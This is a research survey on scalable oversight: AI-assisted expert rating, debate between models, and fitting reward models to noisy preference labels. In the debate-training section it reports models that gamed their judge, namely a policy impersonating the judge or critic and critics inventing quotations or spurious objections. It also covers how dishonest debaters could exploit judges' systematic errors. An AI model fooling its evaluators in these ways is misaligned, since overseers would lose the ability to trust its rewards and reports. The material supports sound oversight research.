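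The first study had 192 online participants. Each answered four questions, giving a probability for each answer, then discussed the questions with GPT-3.5 and answered again. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read the model's best argument for each of the two options.

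Participants' accuracy rose from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 71%. They would have done better by copying the model, which was right 75% of the time (p = 0.007). Of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, participants ended up answering only 72 correctly, and in 20 of those the model had changed its answer during the conversation. In most of the remaining cases, they had noticed contradictions in the model's answers or pieced the right answer together by questioning the model in different ways, which a more consistent model would give them fewer chances to do.

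Reading arguments for both options made people more cautious. They multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 3, compared with about 5 in the other group. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments helped on questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

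In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions. They hired 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a new probability, did about 20 minutes of online research, and gave a final one. The freelancers knew the model was usually but not always correct; its actual accuracy was 75%. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

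The list of suggested points did not help people answer correctly. Those who had it were right 73% of the time, and the others 74% (p = 0.19). In the first wave of 67 people, accuracy was slightly lower with the list, at 72% against 74% (p = 0.027). The second wave of 39 people, who earned $15 for each correct answer, showed no difference. Specialists judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to be useful, so better suggestions might have helped.

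A more worrying result is that people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after looking for evidence, even when the answer was wrong and even when they were paid for being right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People may have counted every true detail in the model's reasoning as support for its conclusion. But on the questions GPT-4 gets wrong, an online search may mislead people whether or not they have seen its answer. Separating the two explanations would require a large group to research the same questions without seeing any answer.

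Ten other freelancers worked without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%, the same as everyone else. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern fits the idea that seeing the answer pulls everyone towards the model's own accuracy. That would raise the scores of the weakest raters and lower those of the strongest, who are the raters a developer wants to hire.

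These results also cast doubt on an earlier success. Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model answered questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were right less often. The likely reason is that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the model. This strategy helps only while people know things the model does not, and it doesn't require them to judge the model's reasoning.

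An expert can be influenced by a model's opinion without seeing it. Recchia and colleagues point out that people who can guess what a capable model would say may lean towards that view. A rater who recognises a leading model's style in a critique might therefore give the critique the benefit of the doubt.

### Doctors and fact-checkers

Both studies deliberately gave participants tasks beyond their expertise, so specialists might resist better. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% even among very experienced ones. *Stuck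 on Suggestions* (2026) describes similar anchoring among users of AI in pathology, and found that time pressure made it worse. More experienced people relied less on the system, which may also lead them to ignore good advice.

Experts can also gain too little from a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on diagnostic cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial with a model customised for collaboration. Clinicians scored 9.9 points higher than those using conventional resources when they saw the model's opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when they formed their own opinion first. The 3-point difference between these two groups could be due to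 chance (p = 0.22).

That trial is the most direct evidence against asking experts to judge first, since it found no benefit. But a developer needs more than average accuracy. When a model is better than the expert, deferring to it raises average accuracy but also copies the model's mistakes into every expert's ratings, and then into the reward model.

Raters who copy the same opinion also look reliable. In a small trial for *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper proves little, but such a change would register as an improvement on any of the usual measures of agreement.

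The form of the help may matter more than its timing. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people checking facts in sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. A fact-checking model was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual raters on 75.1%, but people did better than the model on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. For these sentences, the researchers gave separate groups different parts of the model's output. Without help, raters were right 69.3% of the time. A list of search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3%, and no other kind of help clearly improved it.

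When the model was right, showing raters only quotations raised their accuracy from 71% to 79%, and adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised it to about 85%. When the model was wrong, quotations alone did no harm, but raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than people without help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* had warned that raters given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model, and so add nothing.

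The best overall result, 91.3%, came from accepting the model's verdict where it was confident and giving the rest, with quotations, to several people. A developer could divide critiques between a model judge and experts in the same way, after checking on rated critiques that the judge is right more often when it is more confident.

### Arranging the help

Experts who rate critiques should record a score without help, then read what the assistant has written and record a second score, with a reason for any change. Only the first score can count as independent when the developer measures agreement. The difference between the two shows the assistant's effect. For example, suppose a rater gives 0.05 to the critique that finds an "ought" in Aunt Dahlia's first premise, then reads Claude Opus 4's argument for 0.9 and moves to 0.4. The developer needs both scores to see that the assistant talked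 the expert out of a correct judgement, because the second score alone would suggest a critique of middling quality.

Scoring each critique both before and after seeing the model's help takes more time, but experts may prefer it. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most of the experts asked to oversee an AI system that graded student tests began by grading the tests themselves and comparing the results. If scoring every critique twice takes too long, a random sample is enough to measure how much the help changes experts' scores. LMCA's raters, who saw little benefit in model judgements, could have checked that impression this way.

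The assistant should supply objections and evidence instead of a score. It can quote a sentence and say what is wrong with it, or point to a passage where the author has already answered the critique, so that the rater has a specific claim to check. Giving raters a few texts with planted flaws, and a few that several experts have found sound, will show how often they accept an invented fault. Raters also need enough time to check, or they will defer to the assistant.

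Help that works at first may stop working as raters gain practice. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with raters who had become more practised, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75% to 83%. Showing raters the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the model's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help.

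## Using debate to inform the judge

An assistant that looks for flaws can also invent them, and an expert who doesn't understand the material well enough may not notice. Debate adds a second model to contradict the first. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, reads what both wrote and decides which is right.

### How an exchange becomes a reward

Suppose two models debate whether the critique that finds an "ought" in the first premise of the Aunt Dahlia argument is sound. The first defends the critique by arguing that the premise mentions what Bertie ought to do, so the argument starts from a moral claim. The second replies that the premise only reports a belief, which Aunt Dahlia could hold even if it were false. If the first insists that a belief about what someone ought to do is still a moral matter, the second can point out that, by the same reasoning, "Tom believes the earth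 is flat" would be a claim about the shape of the earth. After a fixed number of turns, the judge gives a verdict.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) turns the verdict into a number by running a model judge eight times on the same exchange. If the judge sides with the first model six times, that model gets a reward of 0.75 and its opponent gets 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so neither model can gain by helping the other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) warns that debaters have an incentive to collude if their rewards aren't directly opposed.

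A developer can have experts read a debate before they rate a critique, so that the reward model learns from better-informed ratings. The developer can also train a policy directly on the judge's verdicts, usually by having one model play both sides. Training on verdicts takes far more of them than people could give, so a model has to act as the judge.

Debate rules also vary. Debaters may choose their positions or be assigned them. They may write in turn, which can favour whoever goes second, or write each round at the same time, without seeing each other's latest text. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent.

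### Why checking one step may be enough

Irving and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that debate lets a judge settle a question too large to check in full, because the judge only has to check the point on which the debaters finally disagree. Suppose a model claims that all sixty references in a research plan support the plan's claims. An expert would need days to check this. But an opponent that has read the references can name the one that doesn't support its claim and quote the relevant passage, so the expert only has to read a page. The same approach works for long arguments. If each round halves the part in dispute, ten rounds can narrow a disagreement over a 1,000-step argument to a single step.

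Irving and colleagues make this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Their judge can only do polynomial-time calculations, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such a judge can check answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found, if one model supplies a proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP.

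A board game shows how debate extends what a judge can decide. Proving that White can force a win from some position requires listing a reply to every possible move by Black at every turn, and the list soon becomes too long for anyone to read. If two perfect players play the game out instead, the judge only has to look at the final position.

Real models don't play perfectly, so debate also depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining it. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only has to find one part that fails. The theorem doesn't establish whether this gives honest debaters an advantage, because that depends on the models, the judge and the subject.

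### Lies that nobody can locate

A debater may know that an opponent's argument is wrong without being able to say where the error is. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, and supports this with a million smaller claims, each stating that the number has no divisor in a certain range. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal the divisors, and finding one could take an impractical amount of computation. At least one of the million claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If the rules require it to name a false one, it will almost certainly guess wrong and lose.

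Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument that an opponent says is flawed somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say that about a sound argument too.

Two proofs show how to avoid obfuscated arguments under certain assumptions. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras assume a step-by-step procedure for reaching the answer, which the honest debater can carry out in polynomial time. Some steps can be human judgements. One debater writes out the steps, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that one. The honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with exponentially more computing power. The number of human judgements required does not grow with the length of the procedure. If those judgements are partly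 random, the proof also requires that small errors in their probabilities have little effect on the final answer. For the prime number, the quick test is a suitable procedure, so the debaters would argue about its steps instead of a million ranges.

The second proof covers debates in which the debaters themselves divide the question into parts. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a protocol in which one debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

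The estimator doesn't have to find the false step. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and the estimator knows that one is false but not which. It can give each step a 99% probability of holding. If we treat the steps as independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the prover has not established its conclusion. If the prover doesn't know which step is false either, it cannot tell which estimates to challenge.

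This protocol lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the honest argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. The 100-step argument is not stable, since raising each step's probability from 99% to 100% would raise the conclusion's from 37% to 100%. An honest prover that relied on such an argument would also fail, and would have to find a more stable one.

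Neither assumption is safe in philosophy. Conceptual questions have no agreed procedure for answering them, so the 2023 proof does not apply. A conclusion supported by several separate considerations is more plausibly stable, but many philosophical arguments are chains of premises that all have to be true, and these are unstable. Both proofs also assume that the judge can be trusted on the last small claim, which is doubtful if that claim is an intuition about freedom.

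### Hidden evidence and visible evidence

In early experiments, debate did best when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about texts that only the debaters could read and quote from. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In a consultancy, the judge hears from only one consultant, so a judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

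In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about texts hidden from the judge. They found a small but significant relationship between how well a model won debates and how much its transcripts helped the judge find the right answer. They also concluded that consultancy rewards strategies that do not seek the truth, because a judge is easier to exploit when no opponent objects.

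The results were weaker when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate on such tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, and found that it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from the debaters finding quotations for the judge. An expert rating a philosophical critique usually has the whole text and needs help checking the reasoning, so tests where the judge sees everything are more relevant.

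### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge, using competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether to agree or disagree with the proposer. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study's consultancy setup was also fair, because the consultant defended its own solution and never had to argue for an answer it would have rejected.

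The main measure was macro-F1. For correct solutions, *precision* is the share of the solutions the judge accepts that really are correct, and *recall* is the share of all correct solutions that the judge accepts. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of this score for correct solutions and the equivalent score for incorrect ones, so it penalises a judge that accepts every solution. If 60% of solutions are correct, such a judge is right 60% of the time, but its F1 is 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.375.

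Under the main prompt, macro-F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. There was no significant difference in the other two. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 1, including for a judge that saw only the solution.

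| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
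| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The gains in the first three rows hold regardless of the baseline, but in mathematics, much of debate's apparent advantage came from consultancy making judges worse. The gpt-oss judge scored 6 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but it scored just as high with only the solution and no arguments.

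In the three successful pairings from the original study, debate mainly reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 points. Judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more useful improvement for a reward model, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the policy for flawed work.

The gain was smaller in two further checks but did not disappear. A simpler prompt for the judge improved consultancy and cut the gain for the larger Qwen pairing on code from 14 points to 7. After a reader objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because it rewards balanced verdicts, the researchers reported that plain accuracy had risen by 8 to 11 points in the same three pairings.

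Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues propose these as general conditions. Among the correct verdicts the researchers examined on the programming problems, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% with consultancy, but in only 16–31% with a critic present.

Even the successful judges depended heavily on the critic. Their macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because critics make more mistakes on hard questions, but the researchers suspect that the judges often just accepted the critic's answer without evaluating it. If so, debate mostly passes a stronger model's opinion on to a weaker one, which is less than the theory predicts but still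 helps when the critic is competent and honest.

Five pairings are also too few to establish the two conditions. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so it is unclear from the data which one matters, or whether both just reflect weaker models. Each critic came from the same model family as its judge and may have missed the same errors.

In the three successful pairings, removing every rebuttal after the first critique changed at most 6% of the judge's verdicts. Because the critic could also agree, these experiments tested something closer to a second opinion than to the contest Irving and colleagues described.

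### Human judges and juries

People benefited from a more adversarial design in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about subjects such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. In one pair about US policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the country banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research into them and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

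The experiments produced 507 human judgements in five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

Debate's large apparent advantage may partly reflect the two groups' different starting points. A group that starts at 41% will tend to improve even if the debate only confuses people into choosing again at random. The percentages come from 92 people who read debates and 80 who used consultancy. Their final accuracy differs by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Better evidence comes from two other groups, who read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests, but accuracy rose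 in all three debate groups.

Carro and colleagues also calculated how accurate groups of these people would have been if they had voted. When each vote was weighted by the voter's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. These figures are consistent with 72 groups, so weighting by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority did. Actual discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

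Weighting by confidence can help only if confident people are right more often. In this study they were, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time. That may not hold in philosophy, where confident people seldom find out they were wrong.

Debate had mixed effects on model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and the larger models probably already knew most of the facts the debates supplied.

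In one study, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered that of panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. In the seven-judge panels of copies, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time, and those in a mistaken minority adopted it 27.8% of the time. The mixed judges also had different personas, so the study doesn't show whether the models or the personas made the difference.

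### Training with an opponent

Debate may not make a good training signal even if its transcripts help the judge, because training changes the debaters. Kenton and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with known answers, using the answers only to measure the results. They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a weaker, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge.

Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

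When a critic trained alongside the policy, the judge kept roughly its earlier accuracy for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the correct answers. The 2-point improvement is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more when there are no known answers, because a developer then can't tell when to stop training.

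The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think that fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such limits. The critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but it received 1 − r whether or not the solution was right, so it learned to attack nearly everything. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the policy reply partly made up for this, so rebuttals may be more useful in training than they were in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

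A 150-word limit may be enough to point out an arithmetic mistake, but a philosopher might need more than that just to show that an argument uses "free" in two senses.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. The policy's accuracy also rose in that study, but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections. The policy could still improve because a judge that is too harsh on every solution can still rank them correctly. But a developer who wanted to show the critiques to experts would have trained a critic that misleads them.

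It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On some tasks, selecting solutions without a critic lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this even when its critiques were not selected. Selecting the strongest critiques as well brought no significant further gain. In contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary trials that an untrained critic was no better than none. Arcadia Alignment's main test had only 28 questions, with selection from about ten outputs at a time. Selection this weak may not produce the tricks that only a trained critic can expose.

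### Judges with predictable weaknesses

Training rewards whatever sways the judge, and presentation alone can sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of these, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches, for example by adding jargon or extra length. The changes moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one model judge's verdict, so such rewrites probably have a smaller effect on average. But training selects speeches in a similar way, many thousands of times.

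A judge's systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones, because a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards claims the judge reliably gets wrong. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that shows how systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and proposes varied juries as a possible remedy. The experiments with human judges do not fully test this danger, because the debaters defended fixed statements and were not trained to exploit those particular judges. A judge who is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions could be right far less often on the questions a trained debater would choose.

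### Debating a question with no known answer

All these experiments measured success against known answers. Carro and colleagues explain that this was deliberate, because a debate about a contested question could show that people changed their minds but not that their judgement improved.

Suppose two models debate whether lack of money reduces a person's freedom, and six of eight experts side with the model that says it does. The developer learns which side most of the experts preferred after reading both. To conclude anything about freedom from that result, the developer needs a reason to think that better arguments tend to win.

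There is a reasonable case that debate can inform the judge even when no answer can be checked, because a debate about a philosophical question contains smaller disputes, some of which can be settled. For example, the comparison with Tom and the flat earth lets readers see the mistake in the Aunt Dahlia critique even if they otherwise disagree about ethics. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can break a vague judgement into local claims like this one, but they stress that their experiments do not show that it can.

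A good argument can also appear in a debate that the wrong side wins. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* analyses 12 debates about formal logic in which the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the wrong verdict. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. A philosopher reading the same transcripts might well have noticed, so a debate may give an expert the objection they needed even if nobody trusts its verdict.

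The opposing argument is that a debate measures how persuasive the debaters are, and that only an answer key can show whether the more persuasive side is right. Kovařík and Carey assess a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, which can't be calculated when nobody knows which answers are accurate. They also expect stronger debaters to win even from the weaker position, so a win may reflect skill. Using the same model on both sides removes differences in general ability, but one position may still be easier to argue convincingly.

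Ambiguity makes this problem worse. The same analysis covered 12 wrong verdicts on general-knowledge questions, and in six of them the dishonest debater won by interpreting an ambiguous question to suit its answer. Philosophical positions give debaters many more chances to do this. LMCA's raters often disagreed about which claim a critique was attacking, and a debater rewarded for winning would learn to choose whichever reading helped its side.

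The judge's existing beliefs may also decide the outcome. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either true or false general beliefs about a topic before judging a debate. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among those with true beliefs, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with false ones. Without an answer key, a developer would see only that each group had moved slightly further towards the view it started with, and couldn't tell which group had improved.

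A judge could write down the claim that decided the debate, and the developer could ask experts who haven't read the debate to assess that claim on its own. If experts with opposite views of the conclusion agree about the claim, the verdict probably rests on more than sympathy for one side. The developer could also have someone rewrite both sides in the same plain style and show them to new judges. If the winner changes, presentation decided the first verdict. Finally, the developer could insert known flaws into philosophical arguments, which are the relevant kind of text, and measure how often debate exposes them.

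These tests would identify many debates whose verdicts should not be used as rewards. In the debate about money and freedom, the deciding claim might be that it sounds odd to call a person born without legs free to walk. LMCA's raters still disagreed about how strong that example was after discussing it. A policy rewarded for winning such debates would learn its judge's intuitions.

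## Fitting the reward model to the judgements

Once experts have judged a few hundred critiques, a developer has to fit a model that can score critiques nobody has rated. The method depends on whether the experts chose between pairs of critiques, wrote criteria or gave scores.

### From comparisons to rewards

Developers usually fit comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each critique a reward r, and assumes that an expert's choice between critiques A and B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

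P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1.21 gives the higher-reward answer a 77% chance, which matches the estimated agreement with TASTE's labels. A difference of 0.12 gives it a 53% chance, which matches the researchers' agreement before filtering and discussion.

In the usual design, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, a language model reads the text, and an extra layer converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number, the reward. For each comparison, training reduces

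loss = −ln P(the preferred critique beats the other).

If the model gave a 77% chance to the critique that the expert picked, the loss is −ln 0.77 = 0.26. If the expert picked the other critique, the loss is −ln 0.23 = 1.47. Each comparison pushes the picked critique's reward up and the other's down, and the size of the push equals the probability that the model gave to the critique the expert didn't pick. If 77 of 100 experts prefer critique A, the pushes cancel out when A's reward is 1.21 higher, because the model then gives A a 77% chance and 77 × 0.23 = 23 × 0.77.

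*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Adding 5 to the reward of every critique of a position would not change the probabilities.

The model also puts all critiques of a position on a single scale. If critique A beats critique B 77% of the time and B beats C 77% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 92% of the time. The judgements of experts from rival schools may not fit such a scale.

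### What wrong labels do to training

Raters misread texts and click the wrong button. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, a true preference p appears in the data as (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With 20% of labels flipped, a 90% preference appears as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and the learned reward difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

Careful raters can also fail to see small differences. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models this noise by dividing every reward difference by a "temperature". The table compares 20% random flips with a temperature of 2.

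| True preference (difference) | With 20% of labels flipped | With temperature doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (0.41) | 56% (0.24) | 55% (0.20) |
| 90% (2.20) | 74% (1.05) | 75% (1.10) |
| 99% (4.60) | 79% (1.35) | 91% (2.30) |

The two kinds of noise have almost the same effect on a 90% preference, but random flips distort obvious choices much more. With 20% of judgements flipped, the learned difference in reward can never exceed ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, however much better one critique is, so the reward model underestimates the gap between a brilliant critique and a worthless one.

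With enough data, neither kind of noise reverses the order of two critiques. But flipping 20% of the labels reduces a 90% preference to 74%, which is 24 points above chance instead of 40, so detecting it takes about (40 / 24)², or 2.8 times, as many comparisons. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The reward model still improved with more data as theory predicts, though less cleanly, probably because the noise takes more comparisons to average out. This is a bigger problem for a developer with a few hundred ratings by philosophers than for one with 300,000 labels.

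In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot responses, with up to 50% of the labels swapped. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses for a small model, while a larger model's gap halved at 33%. Accuracy on new pairs barely showed the damage at first, falling by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped. The small model's scores also became more correlated with response length, rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

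Errors on close calls did more harm than errors on clear ones. Reversing the judgements on the 30% of pairs closest in quality nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the 30% furthest apart left it largely intact. Experts would get fewer close pairs wrong than this test did, since an expert who can't decide between two critiques guesses and is right half the time. But real errors cluster on hard cases too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement and that policy training amplifies the resulting mistakes.

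Benchmark accuracy can make a noisy reward model look better than it is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with random ones only lowered average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84% to 76%. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier findings that having 10% of labels wrong can significantly harm reinforcement learning, and gives about 25% as the typical rate of disagreement between human labellers.

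If the developer knows the error rate, a formula can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the following version for a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information. At ε = 0.2, the correction raises an observed preference of 74% to 90%. This is right if careless mistakes caused the 16-point difference. If 26% of the experts really prefer the other critique, the correction overstates the agreement among them. In philosophy, a developer would first have to find out how much of the disagreement is error.

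### Adding up a rubric

Comparisons don't show why one text is better. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric for each prompt. A model judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, so c is 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The table scores two imaginary responses using the weights from the experiments (1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall).

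| Criterion | Weight | Calculates 780 mEq and recommends all of it | Recommends 150 mEq without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the steps, then the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
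| Explains that the blood values call for caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The first response, which has the risky dose, scores 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32, and the second scores 1.0 / 5.3 = 0.19. The first scores higher because it shows more correct work. A response that meets every criterion would still score highest, but a policy that hasn't yet produced one would learn to prefer the risky response to the safe one.

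Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10. A judge scoring this way can treat the dose as decisive. This version did best overall, but a developer can no longer trace the score to particular criteria.

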